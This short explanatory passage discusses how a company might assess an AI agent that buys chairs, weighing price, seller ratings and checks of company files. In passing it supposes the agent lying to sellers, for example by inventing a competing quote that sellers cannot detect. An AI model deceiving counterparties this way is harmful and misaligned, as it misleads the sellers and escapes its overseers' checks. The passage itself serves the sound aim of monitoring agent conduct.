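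When an AI agent buys chairs for a company, the price alone doesn't show how the agent behaved, because it can get a good price by bargaining honestly, by lying or by finding a desperate seller. Sellers' ratings can add information about whether the agent stalled, ignored questions or withdrew offers, since sellers experience all of this directly. But if the agent invents a competing quote, a seller who never discovers the lie can't report it, and checking the company's files will add more than another questionnaire. In a simple auction where agents submit one sealed bid and exchange no messages, sellers see little of an agent's conduct beyond the bid. Their ratings would then mostly repeat the price, so the company could skip them.
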